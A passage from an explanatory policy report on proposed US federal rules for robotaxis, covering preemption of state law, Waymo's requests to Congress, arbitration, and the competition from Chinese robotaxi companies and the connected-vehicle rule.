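- Companies that develop automated driving systems could test vehicles that don't meet federal standards, with permission to carry paying passengers during the tests. At present only certain established manufacturers may test such vehicles. The Transportation Department could limit the number of vehicles, the mileage and the revenue, so that a test doesn't become an ordinary taxi service.
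- A manufacturer could disable a car's manual controls while the automated system is driving. The Bilirakis text requires that a human driver be able to regain control quickly.

NHTSA may not need Congress for much of this. Smith points out that the agency can rewrite its own standards so companies no longer need exemptions. Tesla has already certified the Cybercab under the current standards. If NHTSA's audit supports that certification, Waymo's third request will be less urgent than it seemed in February.

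### Request four: an accessibility law

Peña's last request was for the AV Accessibility Act. According to Farrah, it would stop states from using driver's license rules to prevent people with disabilities from riding in automated vehicles. It would also require a federal study of how streets and pickup areas could make robotaxis easier to find and board.

The first provision makes sense, since a blind passenger shouldn't need a license to sit in the back seat. Robotaxis could improve travel for blind people. Smith cites a survey in which 60 percent of blind and low-vision people who mainly used ride-hailing reported discrimination, and human drivers often refuse passengers with guide dogs.

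But the law, as Farrah describes it, wouldn't require any company to provide a car that a wheelchair user can enter, which was Senator Duckworth's complaint at the hearing. The House bill also doesn't require the safety case to cover accessibility. Smith suggests adding that requirement and giving priority to exemption requests for vehicles with inclusive designs. He also notes that human drivers often secure a passenger's wheelchair, and that a driverless car may have no one to do this.

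### The argument for preemption

Federal law can displace state law when Congress explicitly forbids certain state rules or when a court decides that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. Congress can also write a savings clause, which lists state powers it means to preserve.

Federal vehicle law already works this way. If a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may generally enforce its own standard for that aspect only if it is identical. There is no federal standard for automated driving, so this rule has little effect on state standards for it. If NHTSA wrote one, it might override state standards on the same subject without a new law from Congress.

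Peña's four requests did not include preemption, and Farrah said at the hearing that he didn't believe in preempting the states, which Cantwell welcomed. But Peña complained of "a fragmented landscape of state regulations", and fixing that would require some states to lose some of their power. The House bill includes a preemption clause, and Farrah wrote that the bill had incorporated many of his group's priorities. Farrah may have meant at the hearing that states never had authority over vehicle design, but a robotaxi's design includes the system that drives it.

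The industry's argument has five steps:

1. Robotaxis crash less than human drivers, so delaying them costs lives.
2. Companies need one set of rules for how a vehicle is built and how it performs.
3. Differing state laws are slowing companies down.
4. Federal requirements would protect the public at least as well as the state rules they displace.
5. Congress should therefore stop states from keeping out vehicles that meet the federal requirements.

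The first step is well supported for injury crashes in the places where Waymo has driven. But the House clause would protect every company that has developed a safety case, including companies with hardly any safety record.

A single set of national rules clearly makes sense for steering wheels and headlights, because manufacturers don't want to build different cars for different states. It makes less sense for software, which a company can adjust by location. Waymo turned off driverless freeway rides across its whole network within days of California's order, and it could have done so just as easily in one state.

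Evidence for the third step is mixed. Waymo expanded from six metropolitan areas in February to at least 13 in November without any new federal law. But it expanded where the law already allowed it, so New York's and Massachusetts's rules may still cause delay. Peña also said uncertainty slows investment, which is plausible but hard to measure from outside.

The fourth step is the weakest, because most of the federal protection doesn't exist yet. Under the House bill, states would lose power as soon as it became law, but NHTSA's safety-case standard wouldn't be due until September 2027. If NHTSA missed the deadline, the only stated consequence would be a report to Congress explaining why. Smith says the agency routinely misses such deadlines. Neither version of the bill gives NHTSA more money or staff, though Farrah supports more funding.

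### The replies

Cantwell was willing to consider preemption, but only as part of "a real law" with "real teeth". She criticized the industry for trying to fit automated vehicles into a 1966 law written for things like bumpers and seat belts. She wanted flexible limits on testing, a clear route to commercial service, and officials who understand the software. Her model was aviation, which she said had shown her why engineers' safety documents need strong government oversight.

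Smith thinks preemption could produce less certainty. He told the committee that he had read many versions of such clauses and found the effect unclear every time. His best evidence is two Supreme Court cases about seat belts and airbags, both decided under the savings clause in the 1966 law. In one, a federal standard let carmakers choose between an airbag and an automatic seat belt, and the Court held that a crash victim could not win a lawsuit over the missing airbag. In the other, carmakers could choose between two kinds of seat belt, and the Court let a victim sue over the weaker one. It took decades to learn how that fairly short clause worked, and the new one is much longer.

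He also argues that letting towns ban automated vehicles makes the technology easier to accept because it gives opponents an outlet, though he wouldn't advise any town to do so. Mackinac Island in Michigan has banned cars for more than a century without endangering the car industry.

This argument works well for small communities but less well for large states. If New York keeps robotaxis out for another ten years and they do prevent most injury crashes, many people will be hurt unnecessarily. Smith would answer that Congress can set federal standards good enough for states to trust, and that many states would then follow willingly, though nobody knows how many.

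The transport unions agree with the industry that Congress should create a federal framework. In *Statement for the Record*, Regan (2026), speaking for the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, calls the piecemeal system "simply untenable." The unions want minimum safety standards that companies must meet before their vehicles go on the road. They also want a trained operator on every automated vehicle used for public transportation, and plans for retraining workers whenever federal money pays for such vehicles.

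An operator on board makes more sense for a bus than for a taxi. A bus may carry dozens of strangers, and somebody has to deal with a fight or a heart attack. Putting an operator in every robotaxi would remove the main reason to build one. The unions have an interest in keeping those jobs and Waymo has an interest in removing them, so neither side's preference is evidence about safety.

Local governments had no witness at the hearing, but Smith described what they do for robotaxi companies. They share school maps and information about special events, and their emergency workers wake sleeping passengers and move stuck cars. He called this help a public subsidy. City officials told him they wanted realistic disaster plans and a way to hold companies responsible for violations that other drivers get tickets for. A company can meet the House bill's safety-case requirement without addressing the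 concerns of the city where it operates.

### Could a state still suspend a robotaxi company?

California's freeway order could have tested the SELF DRIVE Act if the Act had been law in November 2026 and Waymo had challenged the order in court instead of complying.

Under the bill, a state could not prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from introducing an automated vehicle into interstate commerce if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. Waymo installs its driving system in the cars and has a safety case, so it would probably qualify. The clause requires only that the company has developed a safety case, so the quality of that case would not matter at this stage.

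California would reply that it had restricted how the cars operate but had not stopped anyone from introducing them. That distinction works better for Ford, which sells cars to customers who drive them, than for Waymo, which builds cars for its own fleet. Smith raised this problem when he asked whether a state would have any authority over a manufacturer that runs its own robotaxi service.

The state could also point to the savings clause, which protects traffic laws, vehicle registration and congestion management. Driving into a closed lane breaks a traffic law. Waymo could answer that California can write tickets, but that suspending a permit over the software's bad decisions is a judgment about the vehicle's performance.

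Bilirakis's version addresses this point and may weaken the state's position. It protects state authority over a vehicle's operation if that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated driving system. That would cover a state that suspends a company for letting its insurance lapse. But if the state suspended a company because its cars keep entering construction zones, it would have a hard time arguing that the reason was unrelated to the system's performance.

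California might still win, because the protection for traffic laws has no such limit. But the lawsuit could take years, and the court would have to decide whether Waymo's cars could use the freeways in the meantime. A state's power to act quickly is much less useful if every use of it leads to a lawsuit over what Congress meant.

The next table applies the Bilirakis text to other things a state might do. "Unclear" means a court could reasonably rule either way.

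| State action | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ticket a company when its car passes a stopped school bus | Allowed as a traffic law |
| Refuse to let an uninsured robotaxi operate | Allowed |
| Require the company to report serious crashes to the state | Barred, unless the rule is identical to the federal one |
| Require reports of long stops that involve no crash | Probably allowed |
| Require a wheelchair-accessible fleet | Unclear |
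| Require an attentive human driver in every car | Unclear |
| Suspend a fleet for repeated traffic violations | Unclear |

Smith pointed out that a state might defend an attentive-driver requirement as a traffic law, which should worry the bill's supporters. If a court agreed, states that keep driverless cars out could continue to do so despite the clause, while the clause could still cast doubt on a targeted suspension in a state that allows them.

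A better clause would leave vehicle design to the federal government and explicitly let a state restrict or suspend a fleet for violations on its roads, whatever caused them. To protect companies from a hostile state, Congress could require written findings and a quick appeal. Under such a rule, California would only have to show where the cars went, without judging Waymo's code.

### Lawsuits and arbitration

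Under both House versions, meeting the main new requirements doesn't exempt a company from liability at common law, the judge-made law behind most injury suits. Smith asks why the clause names only some provisions. A company might argue that meeting one of the others gave it some protection. This is a real possibility, because in the seat-belt cases the Court found an exception to a savings clause that looked straightforward.

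Neither version deals with arbitration. A pedestrian hit by a Waymo hasn't agreed to the company's terms of service and can sue in court, but an injured passenger may not be able to. States can't easily change this, because the Supreme Court has read the Federal Arbitration Act as overriding state limits on arbitration clauses. So companies already have strong preemption on arbitration, though they lack it elsewhere.

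Smith adds that arbitration is hardest on passengers with disabilities, who may have no other way to travel. A blind person who dislikes a company's terms can't drive instead. Congress can address this, as it did in 2022 when it let victims of sexual assault and harassment avoid forced arbitration. The House vote was 335 to 97. Cantwell told Peña that she would not allow binding arbitration to become normal for cars, but the House bill would leave it in place.

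### The proposals side by side

| | Federal law now | SELF DRIVE Act as introduced | Bilirakis text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before deployment | None on how the system drives | Safety case, without federal approval | Same, with update and monitoring procedures optional |
| Data | Crash reports, but no mileage | Crash reports, plus quarterly mileage for five years | Adds police-reported crashes and allows two more years of mileage |
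| Exemption cap | 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer | Unchanged, but fewer cars would need an exemption | Same |
| State powers | Broad power over driving, little over equipment | States can't keep out a vehicle with a safety case | Same, but protects some powers over operation |
| Lawsuits | Meeting federal standards doesn't rule out liability | Similar protection for the main new duties | Same |

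Senator Markey's AV Safety Data Act focuses on reporting. Congress could pass a data law without settling the dispute over state powers, and the companies have already endorsed the basic idea. The law would be most useful if it covered mileage by city and traffic violations that don't involve a crash, the two largest omissions in the House bill.

The House bill also requires little on emergency response. A company would have to explain how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but it wouldn't have to give cities a disaster plan or answer their calls within a set time. San Francisco's mayor has backed a separate bill in Congress. Farrah's association says it supports requiring plans for working with first responders, so Congress could probably add that requirement without much opposition from the industry.

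### What Congress had done by December 2026

A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act on February 10, six days after the Senate hearing. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes the bill as bipartisan and notes that unions were resisting it. As of early December, the bill doesn't appear to have become law, either alone or as part of another law.

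Cruz and Peña had wanted to put the national framework into the surface transportation bill because Congress eventually has to renew that law. Representatives Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House transportation committee, introduced the House version, the BUILD America 250 Act, in May. It would authorize $580 billion over five years, according to the National Association of Counties' *NACo Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill's automated-vehicle rules are for commercial trucks and buses, not ordinary robotaxis, so it was not the framework Waymo had requested.

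In July, Graves said the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). The Senate was further behind. The leaders of its environment committee said this was partly because several committees write the Senate's highway bill, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026).

Cruz's committee doesn't appear to have approved a framework for robotaxis, but in July it approved a bill by Senator Moreno to ban certain Chinese cars, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026).

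The old transportation law was due to expire on September 30. Two weeks earlier, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026) reported that negotiations had hit "some speed bumps". Congress seems to have missed the deadline for a full renewal, because seven weeks later *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that petitioners were still urging Democrats to abandon the bill. September 30 was also the SELF DRIVE Act's deadline for creating the data repository, so any later version will need new dates.

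Peña told the senators that federal leadership was needed "in this Congress". That Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

The U.S. Department of Transportation has gone ahead with its own plans. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, presents a roadmap for putting safety first, cutting red tape and encouraging innovation. In October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described the plan as a clearer path from limited to broader deployments, for trucks as well as cars.

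A roadmap doesn't bind anyone. To set a standard for how automated systems drive, NHTSA would have to propose a rule, take public comments and publish a final version that can withstand a court challenge. It doesn't appear to have finished such a rule by early December. The department can't raise the exemption cap by itself, because Congress set it. The department can rewrite the equipment standards and require better data, which would give Waymo much of what it asked for and leave California's power to suspend a permit largely unchanged.

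## The argument from Chinese competition

Besides safety, Peña gave Congress another reason to act quickly, which was that American companies are in a race with Chinese ones. Cruz, Farrah and Senator Gary Peters of Michigan made similar arguments. The fullest version is in Peña's written testimony and has four steps:

1. After Waymo, Chinese companies operate the largest fleets of automated vehicles in the world.
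2. They are expanding quickly into other countries, with heavy support from the Chinese state.
3. Without a US national framework, they will set the safety and technical standards for the rest of the world.
4. Congress should therefore pass a national framework.

The claims about fleets and expansion are mostly right. The claim about standards is much weaker, and the conclusion depends on it.

### The Chinese fleets

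China's three leading robotaxi companies are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu, best known for its search engine, runs a service called Apollo Go. The other two specialize in automated driving.

Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, 2026, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It had 1,975 three months earlier, according to a report on its second-quarter results by the trade publication AutoTechInsight. WeRide reported more than 2,300 at the end of October in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Baidu did not disclose its fleet size, as the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) noted in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), but 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026) gives its cities and mileage.

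| Company | Robotaxis | Reach | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 | 13 to 15 US metropolitan areas | More than 500,000 rides a week |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | Aims for 20 cities by the end of 2026 | Fare revenue up almost 400 percent in a year |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 | 13 countries, for all its automated vehicles | 21 rides per car per day in China |
| Apollo Go | Not disclosed | 30 cities | 34 million kilometers from July through September |

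Waymo has more cars than either Pony.ai or WeRide, but fewer than the two combined. Apollo Go's 34 million kilometers are about 21 million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles with nobody behind the wheel from April through June, so Waymo was probably driving more than twice as far as Apollo Go. Baidu's figure for Apollo Go also doesn't separate driverless miles from miles with staff on board.

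WeRide's cars in China seem to be busier than Waymo's, which average about 16 rides a day each if all 4,488 are in service. WeRide advertises a "Level 4" fleet of about 4,100 vehicles, but that number includes buses and street sweepers, so it isn't comparable to Waymo's.

Farrah told the senators in February that Baidu had about 1,700 vehicles and that WeRide had licenses in five countries. By November WeRide had licenses in nine, according to 凤凰网财经's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026). If anything, Farrah understated how fast the Chinese companies were growing.

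### Expansion with American partners

More than 90 percent of WeRide's robotaxi revenue now comes from outside China. Its Middle East fleet grew from about 400 cars at the end of July to about 600 at the end of October. Pony.ai began driverless trials in Dubai and planned a paid service there with hundreds of cars, according to *Pony.ai Advances Dual-engine Business Strategy with Dubai Driverless Robotaxi Deployment* (2026). Apollo Go doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter, so the three Chinese companies are also competing with one another.

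American companies are helping them expand.

| Chinese company | American partner | Place | What they are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide | Uber | Riyadh | Public rides since October 2025 |
| WeRide | Uber | Madrid | Mapping streets, with a license to test |
| Pony.ai | Uber | Five European cities | Planning for more than 2,000 robotaxis |
| Pony.ai | Nvidia | Kazakhstan | Exploring a possible service |
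| Baidu | Uber and Lyft | London | Testing on public roads |

The Riyadh entry comes from WeRide (2025), and the five-city plan comes from *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026). Some of these numbers are only plans. The same article says that Uber and other partners have committed to more than 4,000 Pony.ai robotaxis, but Pony.ai's filing describes agreements for those cars as still under negotiation. The filing is probably right. Pony.ai's service in Zagreb, Croatia, had completed only a few thousand rides by the end of October.

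Uber and Lyft both belong to Farrah's trade association, which warned the committee that China would lead if Congress did nothing. This suggests that some American companies expect to profit whichever country leads, though it doesn't make the warning false. If Congress thinks these partnerships are harmful, it could restrict them directly. The House bill's rules on steering wheels and state powers wouldn't affect them.

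The evidence of state support is less specific. Farrah cites a 2020 national strategy under which at least a fifth of new vehicles sold in 2030 would be capable of Level 4 driving. He adds that the government had issued 16,000 test licenses and approved 32,000 kilometers of road for testing by August 2024. Those are advantages, but neither he nor Peña says how much public money the robotaxi companies had received.

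The Chinese government can also hold the industry back. In late March 2026, some Apollo Go cars stopped unexpectedly in Wuhan, and the company suspended paid rides across the city. Regulators then ordered companies to inspect their operations and fix any problems, and several slowed their expansion, according to 虎嗅. In November, Apollo Go was still running road tests in one Wuhan district to prepare for a staged return. By contrast, Waymo kept adding cities after its cars blocked streets in San Francisco during the blackout.

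State support hasn't made Pony.ai or WeRide profitable either. Pony.ai lost $68.7 million on its operations in the third quarter, on revenue of $44.6 million. Its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now cover their operating costs, but not the cost of research or of expanding to new cities, as 虎嗅's *小马智行* (2026) explains. WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research and development. Its cash and similar assets fell from 7.13 billion yuan to 4.66 billion in nine months, and at that rate they would run out in about 17 months. WeRide's finance chief says they will last more than four years, which would require much lower spending or much higher income. Waymo has a rich parent company, so it may be able to afford losses for longer.

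### Who writes the world's vehicle standards?

Governments write the rules for vehicles, and having the most cars doesn't give a company that power. Many governments coordinate their rules through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that meets in Geneva and works under two treaties.

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, Britain and Japan | Members | Members |
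| United States | Not a member | Member |
| China | Not a member | Member |
| Votes needed to adopt a rule | Four-fifths of the members voting | Consensus |
| Effect of a rule | Countries that apply it accept one another's vehicle approvals | Countries that vote for it must consider adopting it at home |

China has no vote on the regulations that Europe, Britain and Japan use to approve cars. It does have a vote under the 1998 agreement, but it can't pass a global rule if the United States objects.

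The forum has been drafting two matching rules on automated driving, one for each agreement, and planned to vote on them in June 2026. The drafts call for a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring once the cars are in service. This is close to what Waymo wants from Congress, but with more outside checking. The 1958 agreement requires a government authority to approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, while the House bill wouldn't require anyone outside the company to approve the safety case.

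China has some influence over these standards. Its officials helped lead one of the forum's working groups on automated driving, alongside officials from Germany and the United States. China also led the drafting of ISO 34501, an international standard that defines the vocabulary for test scenarios. That vocabulary can shape later rules, but it doesn't set the level of safety a car must meet.

Companies can also gain influence by entering a market early. WeRide and its partners obtained Spain's first national license for Level 4 passenger cars in September 2026. Spanish officials will now learn about robotaxis partly from WeRide's vehicles, and may come to expect the kinds of data and tests that WeRide can provide. Peña's warning is more plausible for a country like this, particularly one with few specialists of its own. But the remedy is for American companies to apply there too, which they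 can do without an act of Congress.

### What an American law could change abroad

Most of the House bill would have little effect on standards in other countries. A regulator in London or Tokyo doesn't need to know whether Massachusetts can keep robotaxis out, or how many vehicles NHTSA can exempt from American equipment rules. Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to carry passengers in London, where it needs permission under British law.

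The safety-case standard is the part of the House bill most likely to matter. Members of the 1998 agreement can nominate their national rules as candidates for global ones, so NHTSA could propose its standard once it's finished. But the bill wouldn't require a standard until September 2027, more than a year after the planned UN vote. American officials already take part in the UN work, and hiring more engineers at NHTSA would probably increase their influence more than a new limit on state powers would.

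Smith told the senators that "Brand America" had a serious credibility problem abroad and that preemption wouldn't solve it, according to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*. He also said that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia. Countries with safer roads have little reason to adopt American vehicle rules just because Congress has passed them. Waymo's crash record, which the company can already show them, is more likely to impress them.

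A framework could still help American companies compete, though less directly. If it opened New York and Massachusetts to robotaxis, Waymo could spread its development costs over more rides and have more money to expand abroad. This economic argument is reasonable, but it would be nearly as strong if China had no robotaxis. It's also unclear whether the House bill would open those states.

Cruz, by contrast, predicted that if Congress failed to act, the country would "simply push" innovation elsewhere. Waymo has grown since then without a new federal law, and its growth gives no sign that innovation is being pushed elsewhere.

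### The connected-vehicle rule

A federal rule already blocks Chinese companies from taking over the US robotaxi market while Congress debates. The Commerce Department issued this connected-vehicle rule in January 2025 out of concern that a hostile government could use a car's software or data connection to spy on people or interfere with the car. The rule applies to passenger vehicles and covers technology from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction.

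| What the rule bars | Starting with |
|---|---|
| Software from those companies that connects the car to outside networks | Model year 2027 |
| Automated driving software from those companies | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of new connected cars by manufacturers with those ties, even if they build the cars in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Connection hardware from those companies, such as cellular modems | Model year 2030 |

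Peña told the committee that the ban on Chinese driving software would begin "this year". The ban starts with model-year 2027 cars, which carmakers begin selling during 2026.

If Pony.ai wanted to start a service in Ohio, it couldn't import its new robotaxis, because they would contain its own driving software. An American carmaker couldn't sell new cars with that software either. Building the cars in Ohio wouldn't help, since the rule also covers manufacturers with Chinese ties that produce cars in the United States. The Commerce Department can authorize exceptions, but Pony.ai would have to persuade it that the security risk was acceptable.

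The rule also exempts software written before March 17, 2026, provided that no company with Chinese ties changes it afterward. That might help a carmaker with old code in its radio, but it wouldn't help a robotaxi company, which has to keep updating its software to fix faults.

The rule doesn't cover lidar, cameras, or ordinary parts such as batteries, motors and bodies. So a US company can still buy a Chinese-built vehicle and add its own driving system, which is what Waymo planned to do.

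### Waymo's Zeekr van

According to SlashGear, Zeekr is a Geely brand, and the vehicle is an electric van that Waymo says Zeekr designed in Sweden. Moreno asked Peña how Waymo could support the connected-vehicle rule and warn about a race with China while "getting in bed with China". He called the plan a backdoor way around the rule.

Peña answered that the Geely vehicles arrive with "no smarts, no connectivity". Waymo designs and manufactures its driving system in Silicon Valley, installs it in Arizona, and shares no information with the Chinese company. He added that a steady supply of vehicles lets Waymo grow faster and so helps the United States keep its lead. Moreno called this "completely ridiculous".

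Peña and Moreno meant different things by the race with China. If the race is to develop the best driving software, buying vans from Geely doesn't help China much, because Geely doesn't get Waymo's software. Geely also sells millions of cars a year, so an order for even a few thousand vans would hardly change its position. But if the race is also about who builds the cars, Moreno has a point, since the money and the assembly jobs go to China. Senator Peters raised the same concern for Michigan's autoworkers. Peña had invited Moreno's challenge by presenting Waymo's success as a national cause.

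Moreno overstated his case when he said that Chinese-made cars couldn't enter the US market. General Motors had sold the Chinese-built Buick Envision there for years. High tariffs keep most Chinese electric cars out, but a robotaxi company can pay more for a vehicle than most families can, because it earns fares from each one all day and the driving system already adds a lot to the cost.

"No smarts" can't be literally true either, since any modern electric car needs software to manage its battery and brakes, but the rule doesn't target that software. The rule doesn't appear to bar the van if it arrives without a modem or other outside connection and Waymo supplies both the connection and the driving software. The same should be true after the hardware ban begins with model year 2030, provided Waymo's modems don't come from a company with Chinese ties.

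Some security risk would remain, because hidden code in the brake controller could be dangerous once Waymo connected the van to the internet. Waymo could reduce that risk by letting an outside laboratory inspect the vans and publish its findings. The findings would also be better evidence than Peña's assurance that the vans have no connectivity.

Peters told Peña he was glad that Waymo was moving away from the partnership. Peña didn't confirm that it was, saying only that Waymo uses a variety of vehicles. Moreno's bill to ban certain Chinese cars, which Cruz's committee approved in July, could force Waymo to end the partnership. If a ban depended on who built the vehicle, Waymo would have to find another supplier, regardless of what it installed in Arizona. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026.
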